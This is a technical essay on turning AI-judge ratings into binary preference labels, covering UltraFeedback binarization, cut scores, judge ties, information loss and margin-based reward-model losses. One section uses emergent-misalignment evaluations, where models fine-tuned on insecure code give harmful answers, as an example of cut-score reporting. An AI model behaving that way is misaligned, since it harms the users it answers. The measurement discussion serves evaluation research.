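Cui and colleagues compared mean ratings with overall scores more directly by training a reward model on each, along with other open datasets. The model trained on mean ratings matched human preferences 71.0 percent of the time across four test sets, and the one trained on overall scores 69.9 percent. Most of the gap came from a single test set. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating four responses together helps GPT-4 apply a consistent standard, though averaging four ratings should also reduce noise by itself.

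Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a page that lists Argilla's versions, describes two later revisions. The first removed prompts that overlapped with TruthfulQA, a benchmark people were using to test the trained models. The second kept all three rejected responses for each chosen one. In the example, that would give K over L, K over M and K over N, still without margins or an order among L, M and N.

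### Pairs in recent training data

Researchers still use the original binarization recipe. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the binarized UltraFeedback dataset, with 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. This version leaves out more than four fifths of the roughly 340,000 pairs in the full dataset.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applied the same pairing rule to responses from its own pool of models. The chosen responses had an average judge score of 4.75 and the rejected ones 3.81, so a rejected response was often just slightly worse than the best of four. The paper also tested methods that select two strong responses for each pair, but warns that these pairs provide less training signal because the rejected response is too good.

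Most leading AI companies don't publish their preference pairs, so most of what is known about current practice comes from open datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared five of them: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. Some contain only binary pairs, with no record of how much better the chosen response was. The paper estimated the difference by scoring both responses in each pair with FsfairX, a separate reward model.

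FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of the pairs in four of the datasets. It agreed more often on the code pairs, where a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse response easier to spot. Not all of the disagreements are labelling errors, because FsfairX makes mistakes too and some pairs have no clear winner. With the original ratings, an analyst could check whether the disagreements were mostly on pairs with close ratings.

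Djuhera and colleagues used these scores, along with task type and ratings of prompt quality, to filter the five datasets into a new one. It was 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the originals, and produced better models. The filtering changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing doubtful pairs.

*Helpful or Safe?* examines which values the binarized UltraFeedback labels reflect. It scored 500 random pairs with two general reward models, which matched the labels on 73.0 and 74.6 percent of them. A third scorer, trained to assess safety, matched the labels on only 45.2 percent. The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

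A figure of 45.2 percent is only slightly below chance, so it mostly suggests that the labels contain little information about safety. The main reason is that GPT-4 never rated the responses for safety, so keeping all four of its ratings instead of binarizing them wouldn't have supplied a safety score. Binarizing did hide cases where, for example, a helpful response was preferred to a more truthful one.

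### The same rate from very different models

Cut scores are more common in evaluation, where researchers want to report how often a model misbehaves. For example, they are used in research on emergent misalignment, such as the harmful aims that can follow training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that the original 2025 study reported misalignment rates of 20 percent on eight questions selected for their interesting results and 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions.

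The share of responses labeled misaligned depends on where the cut score is and how many ratings lie near it. Suppose a judge rates 100 responses from each of two models on a scale where 10 means fully aligned. With a cut score of 4, any response rated 3 or lower counts as misaligned.

| Rating | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Misaligned** | **10%** | **10%** |
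| **Average rating** | **9.0** | **3.9** |

Model U is usually fine and occasionally terrible, while Model V is almost always poor. If a new judge were one point stricter, V's misalignment rate would rise to 100 percent and U's would stay at 10 percent. Reporting the rate at several cut scores would show this difference.

An average rating, by contrast, doesn't show whether a few responses changed a lot or many changed a little. Schreiber and Goldstein compared the average ratings of the same model trained on insecure code and on secure code, and for GPT-4o the gap was 2.38 points on the 0-to-10 scale. This gap could arise if 24 percent of the responses fell from 10 to 0, or if every response fell from 10 to about 7.6. With a cut score of 4, the first case would add 24 percentage points to the misalignment rate and the second would add nothing.

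Schreiber and Goldstein report that definitions based on proportions classified their models the same way as definitions based on averages. That supports their conclusion about which models became misaligned, but not necessarily about how badly. Their classification is itself a kind of binarizing, because it depends on whether a gap is statistically significant. In one training run, Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 points was significant and counted as misalignment, while Llama 3.1 70B's gap of 0.99 points was not significant and did not count.

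### Voting first or averaging first

When several judges rate the same response, an analyst can average the ratings and then apply the cut score, or apply the cut score to each rating and then take a majority vote. The two methods can give different labels. Suppose the cut score is 3 and three judges rate a response 5, 2 and 2. The response passes on its average of 3 but fails the vote, because two of the ratings are below 3. If the ratings are 1, 3 and 3, the response fails on its average of 2.3 but passes the vote.

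Pairing has the same problem. If three judges rate one response 5, 2 and 2, respectively, and another 2, 3 and 3, the first has the higher average, 3 to 2.7, but two of the three judges prefer the second.

Whether to average the ratings before cutting them or cut each rating and then take a vote depends on why the ratings differ. If one judge rates higher than the others because it is lenient, a vote limits its influence, though correcting for its leniency first would be better. If its higher rating reflects a real strength that the others missed, the average preserves some of that information. Averaging also assumes equal steps between ratings, while voting requires only that the ratings be ordered.

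*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models for social stereotypes. Three judges (Qwen Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) sorted 8,000 explanations written by the models into five classes: endorsement, qualified endorsement, neutral analysis, denial or refusal. These classes have no meaningful average, so the choice of order was between two kinds of vote.

In 672 cases, the three judges picked three different classes. An older version of the procedure let one judge settle such cases. Gan and colleagues instead reduced each judge's class to "biased" (either kind of endorsement) or "not biased" and then took the majority. When the judges choose endorsement, qualified endorsement and denial, the new procedure returns "biased", while the old one returned "not biased" if the deciding judge had chosen denial.

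Binarizing first changed 171 conclusions. These were 2 percent of all explanations but a quarter of the three-way splits, the only cases where the two procedures can differ. The order therefore matters more when judges disagree more often.

Binarizing also makes annotators look more reliable. In a mixed sample of 300 responses, two people agreed on which of the five classes fit an explanation 73 percent of the time and on the binary label 94 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Some of their disagreements were about degree, such as full or qualified endorsement, and didn't count under the binary labels. The binary comparison also leaves out 45 more cases, because it excludes any explanation that either person found impossible to classify.

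### Comparing responses directly

A developer can skip the ratings and ask a judge which of two responses is better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* replaced the labels on UltraFeedback's pairs, which were derived from GPT-4's ratings, with labels from PairRM, a model that compares responses, so that its old and new data would have the same annotator.

Preference pairs derived from a single set of ratings can't contradict each other, because if K scored above M and M above N, K also scored above N. A judge that compares responses two at a time may prefer K to M, M to N and N to K. But ratings often tie, and a direct comparison may still find a difference between the tied responses.

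A binary label may also record a preference that the judge doesn't have. The simplest test is to show a judge the same text twice. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this with responses from the benchmark RewardBench 2, allowing the judge to declare a tie. They tested Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.6 35B, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and gpt-oss-120b on 102 responses each, with a neutral prompt and a stricter one. The judges never preferred one copy over the other, except that gpt-oss-120b did so twice with the neutral prompt. A fifth judge, Qwen3.5 35B, declared a tie for all 485 responses in a larger test.

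A judge that ties identical ordinary texts may still pick a winner between two blank responses. Llama 3.1 8B tied all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it picked a winner in all 80 comparisons where both responses were empty or contained only spaces. Averaging over all 120 comparisons would suggest that it picks a winner between equivalent responses two thirds of the time. Developers can avoid this problem by removing blank responses before judging.

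Judges find it harder to declare a tie between different responses of similar quality. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of responses that were worded differently but met the same checklist requirements, and showed judges each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Share of comparisons with a winner | Same position won both times | Same response won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 58 of 60 pairs | 2 of 60 pairs |
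| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 32 of 60 pairs | 27 of 60 pairs |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26% | 5 of 60 pairs | 0 of 60 pairs |

Llama's winners depended almost entirely on the order of the responses, so its labels for these pairs would be noise. Qwen2.5 14B's 27 consistent choices are harder to interpret, because two responses can meet the same requirements and still differ in clarity. The pairs came from only ten tasks, and all three judges are fairly old.

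Newer judges recognized ties well when equality had an exact meaning. Usami and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 Flash Next, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super on 96 pairs of short programs that were written differently but produced the same output for every permitted input. When told to consider only correctness, all three judges called every pair a tie in both presentation orders. Judges of ordinary prose rarely have such a clear criterion.

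Encouraging ties can make the remaining labels more accurate, but it leaves fewer of them. For each judge and prompt, the RewardBench 2 experiment also included 204 comparisons in which the benchmark identified one response as better. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5 32B was right 168 times, wrong 35 times and tied once. With the stricter prompt, it was right 120 times, wrong 16 times and tied 67 times, with one unusable answer. Dropping the ties would leave 136 labels that are 88 percent correct with the stricter prompt, compared with 203 that are 83 percent correct with the neutral one. The stricter prompt did not help Qwen3.6 35B, whose ties rose from 3 to 14 and whose wrong choices rose from 23 to 28.

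## How much information a binary label loses

A binary label can preserve almost all the information about which response is better while losing most of the information about how much better it is. Statisticians worked out this loss long before AI judges existed, because researchers in other fields also split scales in two. MacCallum (2002) documents the practice in social, developmental and clinical psychology. According to *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, its main attraction is that two groups are easy to analyse and present.

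### What a cut score costs

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated what happens to the correlation between two measurements when a researcher splits one of them into "high" and "low". If both measurements follow a normal distribution, the split multiplies the correlation by

$$e = \frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $c$ is the distance of the cut from the mean in standard deviations, $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the normal curve at that point, and $p$ is the share of cases on one side. The share of variance that one measurement explains in the other shrinks by $e^2$.

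| Position of the cut | Share that pass | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50% | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 44% |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 27% |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a judge gives higher ratings to longer answers, and the true correlation is 0.3. With 80 answers, a standard test has a 78 percent chance of detecting it. If the developer first splits the ratings at the mean, the chance falls to 57 percent, about the same as using the full ratings of only 50 answers. Splitting them one standard deviation from the mean loses as much power as discarding 45 of the 80 answers. Cuts near the end of a scale, which researchers often use to isolate the clear cases, lose the most information.

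These figures depend on the ratings being normally distributed. Cohen thought that real data might keep 1 to 15 percent more of the correlation, but AI ratings can be much further from normal than that. In the emergent misalignment study, GPT-4.1-mini gave most completions either a 0 or a 10. Splitting such ratings at the middle of the scale loses very little information, because the judge had already nearly binarized them.

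Evidence from medicine suggests that researchers underestimate how much information binary outcomes lose. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a blog post signed Erik, describes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomized clinical trials, 66 percent of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes had more participants on average than the others, but larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Some outcomes, such as death, are binary by nature, and the two groups tested different treatments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of converting a scale to a binary outcome. But it suggests that the larger samples were not large enough to make up for the lost information.

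A binary decision can still be based on a finer measurement, although a common defence of cut scores is that the final decision is binary anyway. One reader of the post replied that a track coach must either select a runner or not, but doesn't replace the stopwatch with one that shows only "fast" and "slow". The same applies to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

Another reader, Mathias, gave a case in which a cut shows a difference between groups that doesn't appear in their averages. If two groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the share below −0.5 is 31 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second. A team that mainly fears very bad responses should therefore look at the share below a cut as well as the average, and it can calculate both if it keeps the ratings.

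### What the sign of a comparison reveals

Labels from pairwise comparisons need a separate calculation. Let δ be the true difference in quality between two responses, on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the judge perceives a difference $x = \delta + \varepsilon$, where the noise ε has a standard logistic distribution. A perfectly fine-grained label would record $x$, while a binary label records only whether $x$ is positive.

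*Fisher information* measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity such as δ. It is the average squared slope of the observation's log-probability as δ changes. With $n$ independent observations, each with information $I$, the smallest achievable standard error is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$.

For an exact reading, the slope is $2\sigma(x-\delta) - 1$, where σ is the logistic function. Since $x - \delta$ is the noise, $\sigma(x-\delta)$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The information is therefore

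$$I_{\text{exact}} = \int_0^1 (2u-1)^2\,du = \frac{1}{3},$$

whatever the true difference.

The sign is positive with probability $p = \sigma(\delta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and the information in a yes-or-no observation is the squared slope divided by $p(1-p)$, so

$$I_{\text{sign}} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

The sign keeps a share $3p(1-p)$ of the information in an exact reading. The information in a label with more levels is calculated the same way, by dividing the squared slope of each level's probability by that probability and summing the results. In the table, a tie is a perceived difference between −0.5 and 0.5, and the seven-level label adds boundaries at ±1.5 and ±2.5.

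| True difference | Chance that the better response wins | Kept by the sign | Kept by win, tie or loss | Kept by seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 75% | 96% |
| 2 | 88% | 31% | 45% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 14% | 21% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% | 9% | 45% |

(With normal noise, the sign would keep 64 percent at a difference of 0, which is Cohen's figure for a cut at the mean.)

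Binarizing loses the most information about clear wins, because the sign hardly changes once a win is nearly certain. A response that is better by 3 points wins 95 percent of the time and one that is better by 4 wins 98 percent of the time, so a win is weak evidence of which difference is the true one. The exact reading rises by a full point between the two. It takes about seven binary verdicts to match one exact reading at a difference of 3, while four verdicts match three readings at a difference of 0.

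Seven-level labels have the same problem at larger differences. The highest level begins at 2.5, so it can't distinguish a difference of 4 from one of 6. For differences up to 2, seven well-placed levels keep nearly all the information. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows where the boundaries are and that the judge uses all seven levels, so it gives an upper limit on how much information graded labels keep. A judge that puts most of its ratings in a few categories will keep less.

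All these percentages are about the *size* of the difference. A clear win leaves little doubt about the direction, and a developer who only needs the direction loses little when a binary label omits the size.

### How Bradley–Terry recovers strength from inconsistency

The Bradley–Terry model can estimate margins from binary labels only when the verdicts sometimes disagree. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is log(73/27), or about 1. If A wins 95, it is about 2.9. If A wins all 100, the estimate is infinite, whether the true difference is large or enormous.

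Preference data usually contains even less information. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses, which is not enough to estimate how often the loser would have won. Repeating the comparison won't help if the judge is nearly deterministic. Judge X, who rates A at 5, B at 4 and D at 1, would prefer A to B in 100 out of 100 comparisons, and A to D just as often, so the verdicts would not show that A leads B by 1 point and D by 4.

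A reward model can still learn something about preference strength from binary labels by combining different pairs. If responses with invented citations lose to almost everything, including fairly weak responses, the model can learn to give them a very low reward. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that a model trained on binary labels can learn how strong a preference is only through this kind of generalization. Knowing the strength also helps to establish order. The labels "A beat B" and "A beat C" don't show whether B is better than C, but if A is much better than C and only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C, even if nobody compared them.

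Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show that when rewards are a linear function of a response's features, the variance of estimates from choices alone increases exponentially with the size of the rewards. This follows from the formula above, since $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\delta}$ when $\delta$ is large.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) addresses this loss by recording how long a person takes to choose. It assumes that a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option, which happens sooner when the options are far apart in reward. Under that model, with a suitable unit, the difference in reward equals the average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by the average decision time. Two nearly certain choices can still differ in speed. The paper found that response times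 help with strong preferences, where the table suggests that extra information should matter, and add little for weak ones.

These results are about people. A language model's response time mostly reflects how much text it generates, so the probability it assigns to each verdict is a more natural signal of strength for AI judges.

### Signs survive a change of scale

Binary labels from pairs have an advantage when nobody knows what a judge's numbers mean. If a strictly increasing function $g$ converts one judge's ratings to another's, then $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, so both judges pick the same winner even if $g$ stretches or compresses parts of the scale.

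For every margin to stay the same as well, $g(a) - g(b)$ would have to equal $a - b$ for all ratings. Holding $b$ fixed shows that $g(a)$ must be $a$ plus a constant. Margins therefore stay the same only when a change in severity moves every rating equally. Multiplying the ratings by a constant keeps the *ratios* between margins. That is enough if one judge rated everything, because a developer can estimate the unit, but not if several judges contributed. In a dataset that mixes judges X and Y, "A over D" would have a margin of 4 or 2 depending on who rated the pair.

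Binary labels have an advantage over margins when a provider replaces a judge partway through data collection. A new version that is stricter by the same amount with every response leaves the margins unchanged, but one that spaces its ratings differently changes them. The winners stay the same in both cases, as long as the same version rated both responses.

This protection has limits. A judge that merges 4 and 5 into one category turns some wins into ties. A judge that favours long answers changes the order of the responses, and converting the ratings to binary labels doesn't correct that error. Labels from a cut score lack this protection, since a stricter judge passes fewer responses.

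Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of preference strengths within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. A fast annotator's response times can't be compared with a slow annotator's, but each annotator's quickest choices probably reflect their strongest preferences. This works for a signal measured directly on each comparison, but it is less safe for margins calculated from ratings, because stretching the rating scale unevenly can change which margin is larger.

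### When the size of a margin is only noise

Xu and colleagues make a stronger case for binary labels by proving that, under certain conditions, discarding the margins makes it easier to recover the correct ranking.

In their model, a comparison produces a whole number $Y$ between $-K$ and $K$, excluding 0. The sign records the winner and the size records how strongly the annotator preferred it. If γ is the true difference between the items, the probability of each outcome is

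$$P(Y = k) \propto \exp\left[\phi(\text{sign}(k)\,\gamma) + \psi(|k|)\right].$$

The function φ makes wins by the better item more likely, and ψ determines how common each size is. For positive outcomes, the term $\phi(\gamma)$ is the same whatever the size, so it cancels:

$$P(Y = k \mid Y > 0) = \frac{e^{\psi(k)}}{e^{\psi(1)} + \dots + e^{\psi(K)}}.$$

Once the winner is known, the size of the margin does not depend on the true difference γ, so a large margin is no more likely when the difference is huge than when it is tiny. The sign is therefore *sufficient* for γ, meaning that it contains all the information the observation provides about γ. The size is random noise that multiplies the sign.

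Suppose A wins 60 percent of comparisons with B, and the winner's margin is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, whichever item wins. Counting A's wins as +1 and losses as −1 gives an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96, while using the signed margins gives an average of 0.5 and a variance of 7.25. The squared average divided by the variance is 0.042 for the signs and 0.034 for the margins. An analyst who adds up the margins therefore needs about 21 percent more comparisons to reach the same confidence. After 100 comparisons, the normal approximation gives a 2.1 percent chance of ranking the items wrongly with signs and 3.2 percent with margins. After 400, the chance is about 2 in 100,000 with signs and 10 in 100,000 with margins.

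Xu and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two risks tends to zero as the number of comparisons grows, both for two items and for a full ranking. The result applies to the counting method, which adds up the outcomes. In their simulations with two items, binary labels did better only above a certain number of comparisons, but with 40 items they did better in every case.

The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the size of a perceived difference carries no information, which is false in the model with logistic noise. In that model, the perceived difference is above 2.5 in 15 percent of perceived wins when the responses are equally good, and in 43 percent when the true difference is 2. Averaging the exact perceived differences in that model identifies the better of two similar responses with about 18 percent fewer comparisons than counting wins.

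Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. In all three, large margins are rarer than small ones. Many other models would also predict this pattern, and the pattern doesn't show that large margins are equally common between close and distant rivals. In basketball, one would expect a much stronger team to win by more.

Their test on real data used people's ratings of films on a scale of 1 to 5. For each pair of popular films, they estimated the better one from 70 percent of the users who had rated both, either by adding up the rating differences or by counting wins. They then predicted which film each remaining user preferred. Counting wins was more accurate, and the difference was highly significant. But a method does best on this test by predicting what the majority prefers, which counting wins estimates directly. If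 60 percent of users slightly prefer one film and 40 percent strongly prefer the other, the sum of differences may favour the second film and so predict most users' preferences wrongly. The experiment did not test margins in AI ratings, because they used UltraFeedback only to show how common each size of margin was.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) start from a different assumption and reach the opposite conclusion. They give each label a value between 0 and 1 and require the average value to equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. "Slightly better" might be 0.75, and they suggest telling annotators that it means 75 percent of people would agree.

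Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the first response. A binary label would be 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance would be 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, they could choose the tie 40 percent of the time and the first response 60 percent of the time. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that such less noisy labels reduce a reward model's tendency to fit noise, and in their experiments finer labels gave more accurate reward models.

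Both theorems can be correct because they make different assumptions about the judge. Liu and colleagues assume that graded labels are right on average, while Xu and colleagues assume that the grades are unrelated to the true difference. A compressed or badly spaced scale violates the first assumption but doesn't necessarily satisfy the second.

### Ranking chatbots without correct labels

Binary labels also have an advantage when no human labels are available to check the judge. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) study when a judge's ratings can still rank chatbots correctly, assuming unlimited data and a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes with every chatbot.

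If every response is either good or bad, the better chatbot has the higher pass rate as long as the judge passes good responses more often than bad ones. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of good responses and 30 percent of bad ones. A chatbot whose responses are good half the time has a pass rate of 60 percent, and one whose responses are good 60 percent of the time has a pass rate of 66 percent. We don't need to know the judge's 90 and 30 percent rates to rank the chatbots.

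With three or more levels, unknown mistakes can reverse the ranking. The following example has two chatbots, R and S.

| Level | R's ratings | S's ratings | R's true quality if the judge is lenient | S's true quality if the judge is lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 65% | 20% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| **Average** | **2.20** | **2.15** | **2.00** | **2.05** |

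If the judge makes no mistakes, R is better on average. But if the judge is lenient and gives a 2 to half of the responses that deserve a 1, the same ratings would mean that S is better. We can't find out which is true by collecting more ratings from this judge.

Binarizing the ratings changes what the comparison measures. R passes more often with a cut score of 3, and S passes more often with a cut score of 2. Both results hold whether or not the judge is lenient, because R gives more excellent responses and S gives fewer bad ones. The analyst still has to decide whether giving excellent responses or avoiding bad ones matters more.

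Binarizing also doesn't always secure the two-level guarantee, because the theorem requires the judge to make the same mistakes with every chatbot. If a judge passes 70 percent of the responses that deserve a 2 and 95 percent of those that deserve a 3, its pass rate for "acceptable" responses depends on each chatbot's mix of 2s and 3s. Its error rate therefore differs between chatbots with different mixes.

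The practical difference seems smaller than the theoretical one. Vossler and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini grade 19 models. Rankings by average score correlated with the correct ranking at 0.72 and 0.83 on two benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, and at 0.76 on mathematics problems with three levels. With existing ratings by other judges on longer scales, the correlations were 0.89 for summaries and 0.97 for MT-Bench conversations. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the number of levels, but they show that graded ratings can produce good rankings when models differ widely in quality.

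The uncertainty did show up on the mathematics problems. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate 95 percent intervals for each chatbot's rank. When the model assumed that the judges made the same mistakes with every chatbot, the intervals contained the true rank only 56 percent of the time. Relaxing that assumption as far as the researchers tried raised this to 90 percent. On the two right-or-wrong benchmarks, the intervals contained the true rank 85 and 93 percent of the time under the original assumption.

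### Why choosing between models needs magnitudes

Whitfill and Slocum argue that ranking the responses to each prompt is not enough to choose the best model. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another has slightly better style on two prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall.

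They turn this into an impossibility theorem with a short proof. In the proof, two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but the first cares more about prompt 1 and the second cares more about prompt 2, so they prefer different models. Their binary labels are identical, so any training method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model no matter how many labels are collected.

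Uncertain outcomes create a similar problem, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. Suppose one chatbot's responses deserve a 5 in 80 percent of cases and a 1 in the rest, while another's always deserve a 4. The first wins 80 percent of comparisons and has the higher average, 4.2 against 4. But if a 5 is really worth only 4.1, the first chatbot's average drops to about 3.5. The binary labels are the same in both cases, even though the chatbot with the higher average is different.

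Bradley–Terry can't recover how much an improvement is worth, even with many annotators. Nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct medical advice to incorrect advice, so the model would give both improvements about the same strength. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. These took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than binary labels.

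In one experiment, annotators gave both kinds of label for two imaginary models that differed on three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on binary labels did so in 83 percent. Binary labels thus usually led to the right choice, even in an experiment built around trade-offs. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the payments were right 92 percent of the time and the binary labels 33 percent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because some annotators had no preference.)

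Whitfill and Slocum also trained small chatbots on the full dataset, using either payments or binary labels. The choice mainly changed which pairs the chatbots got right. Overall, they favoured the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6 percent with payments and 51.1 percent with binary labels. Weighting each pair by what people would pay widened the gap, with payments at 56.7 percent and binary labels at 52.8 percent. On purely stylistic differences, binary labels did better, at 66.7 percent against 55.6 percent.

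They also argue that Bradley–Terry is wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but this evidence is weaker. The model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair. The payments come from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution depends on which pairs the researchers chose.

The impossibility theorem doesn't justify using the margins between AI ratings, though the theorem itself is hard to dispute. Whitfill and Slocum themselves reject ordinary rating scales, because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. A judge also usually rates a response by how well it answers its own prompt. Two responses to a request for a limerick can be rated 5 and 1, and so can two responses to a question about a drug dosage. The margin is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't show which mistake is more serious. The judge would have to rate the stakes as well to make the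 trade-off that the theorem describes.

### Testing whether margins carry information

A developer can test which assumption is closer to the truth for a particular judge by checking whether an independent judge or person is more likely to confirm the winner when the margin is large. The two models make different predictions when, for example, half of the pairs have a true difference of 0.5, the other half have a difference of 3, and a second judge has independent logistic noise.

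| First judge's margin | Confirmed if margins follow the logistic model | Confirmed if sizes are noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 60% | 72% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 72% | 72% |
| Above 2.5 | 86% | 72% |

A few hundred pairs at each margin would distinguish these patterns, since a 60 percent rate measured on 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. UltraFeedback would suit this test because its original ratings are public. Kaufmann and colleagues offer a more direct measure, the correlation between the true and estimated sizes of the differences, but real data rarely includes the true sizes.

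The available evidence suggests that the strength of a preference often carries some information. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge compared persuasive arguments, and the researchers used its earlier comparisons to estimate how far apart the arguments were. The judge's choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument, and at 0.66 among pairs with a large estimated gap. People also agreed with each other more on those pairs. However, the reported p-value implies that there were only about 16 such pairs, so the higher correlation could easily be chance.

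*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested stated confidence instead of a margin. A judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people 92.8 percent of the time at confidence 5 (69 comparisons), had mixed results at 4, and agreed at roughly the rate of chance at 2 or 3. A two-level label recording only whether the judge was fully confident would therefore have kept much of the useful information.

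The confirmation has to be independent, so a second run of the same judge doesn't count. Another AI judge may share the first one's errors. For example, two judges that both favour long answers would agree most often when one answer is much longer. People are a better check if they agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between raters was 0.97, so inconsistency among the people was unlikely to explain why two AI judges disagreed with them.

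The developer should also run the test separately for each kind of task. Code with a syntax error may produce both large margins and easy agreement, while essays produce neither. Pooling the two would make margins seem to predict agreement even if they didn't within either task.

If confirmation rises with the margin, the developer can also use the results to decide how much each margin should count. Suppose people confirm 60 percent of 1-point margins and 86 percent of 3-point margins. The log-odds of confirmation are about 0.4 and 1.8, so the 3-point margin should count about four and a half times as much as the 1-point margin, even though it is only three times as large. If the confirmation rate is the same for 3-point and 4-point margins, the developer can merge them without losing any information that the test can detect.

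## Reward models trained on order or margin

The plain Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner of each pair. Developers who also have ratings or preference strengths can change the loss so that the size of a win affects training. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each based on a different assumption about what a grade means.

### Six losses

In these formulas, Δ is the reward gap, $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$. The plain loss described earlier is then

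$$-\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Meta introduced the *margin loss* in *Llama 2* (2023). It subtracts a number $m$ from the gap, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences:

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m).$$

A developer can also calculate $m$ from ratings. In the example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. This loss treats one point on the rating scale as one unit of reward.

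Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved $m$ outside the logarithm to make the *scaled loss*:

$$-m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Under the scaled loss, a pair with $m = 3$ counts as much as three copies of it would under the plain loss. This assumes that a stronger preference deserves proportionally more weight, which matters when annotators disagree. Suppose 80 percent of them find A slightly better than B ($m = 1$) and 20 percent find B much better ($m = 3$). The plain loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The scaled loss is lowest when the difference is log(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, because it gives the minority's stronger preferences three times the weight.

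A *soft label* replaces "the chosen response won" with a probability $p$ that it would win:

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

Afsharrad and colleagues credit this version to Apple's 2024 report on its language models and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible probabilities for four levels of preference. The loss is only as good as these probabilities, which someone has to choose or estimate.

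*Regression* trains the model to predict each response's rating $y$ by minimizing the squared error, $(r - y)^2$, so it doesn't need pairs. A one-point error adds the same amount to the loss anywhere on the scale, so this loss treats the ratings as interval data.

*Ordinal regression*, which Afsharrad and colleagues propose for preference strengths, learns where one grade ends and the next begins. If $\zeta_k$ is the boundary at which level $k$ starts, the loss is

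$$-\log\left[\sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of exactly level $k$. This is the graded response model again, with the reward gap in place of latent quality and a discrimination of 1. It assumes the levels are ordered and that all annotators share the same boundaries, but the levels can be any distance apart.

### The pull on one strongly preferred pair

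Suppose an annotator marked one response as much better than another. The table shows how fast each loss falls as the model widens the gap between the two responses' scores. I will call this rate the pull. When the pull is negative, training narrows the gap.

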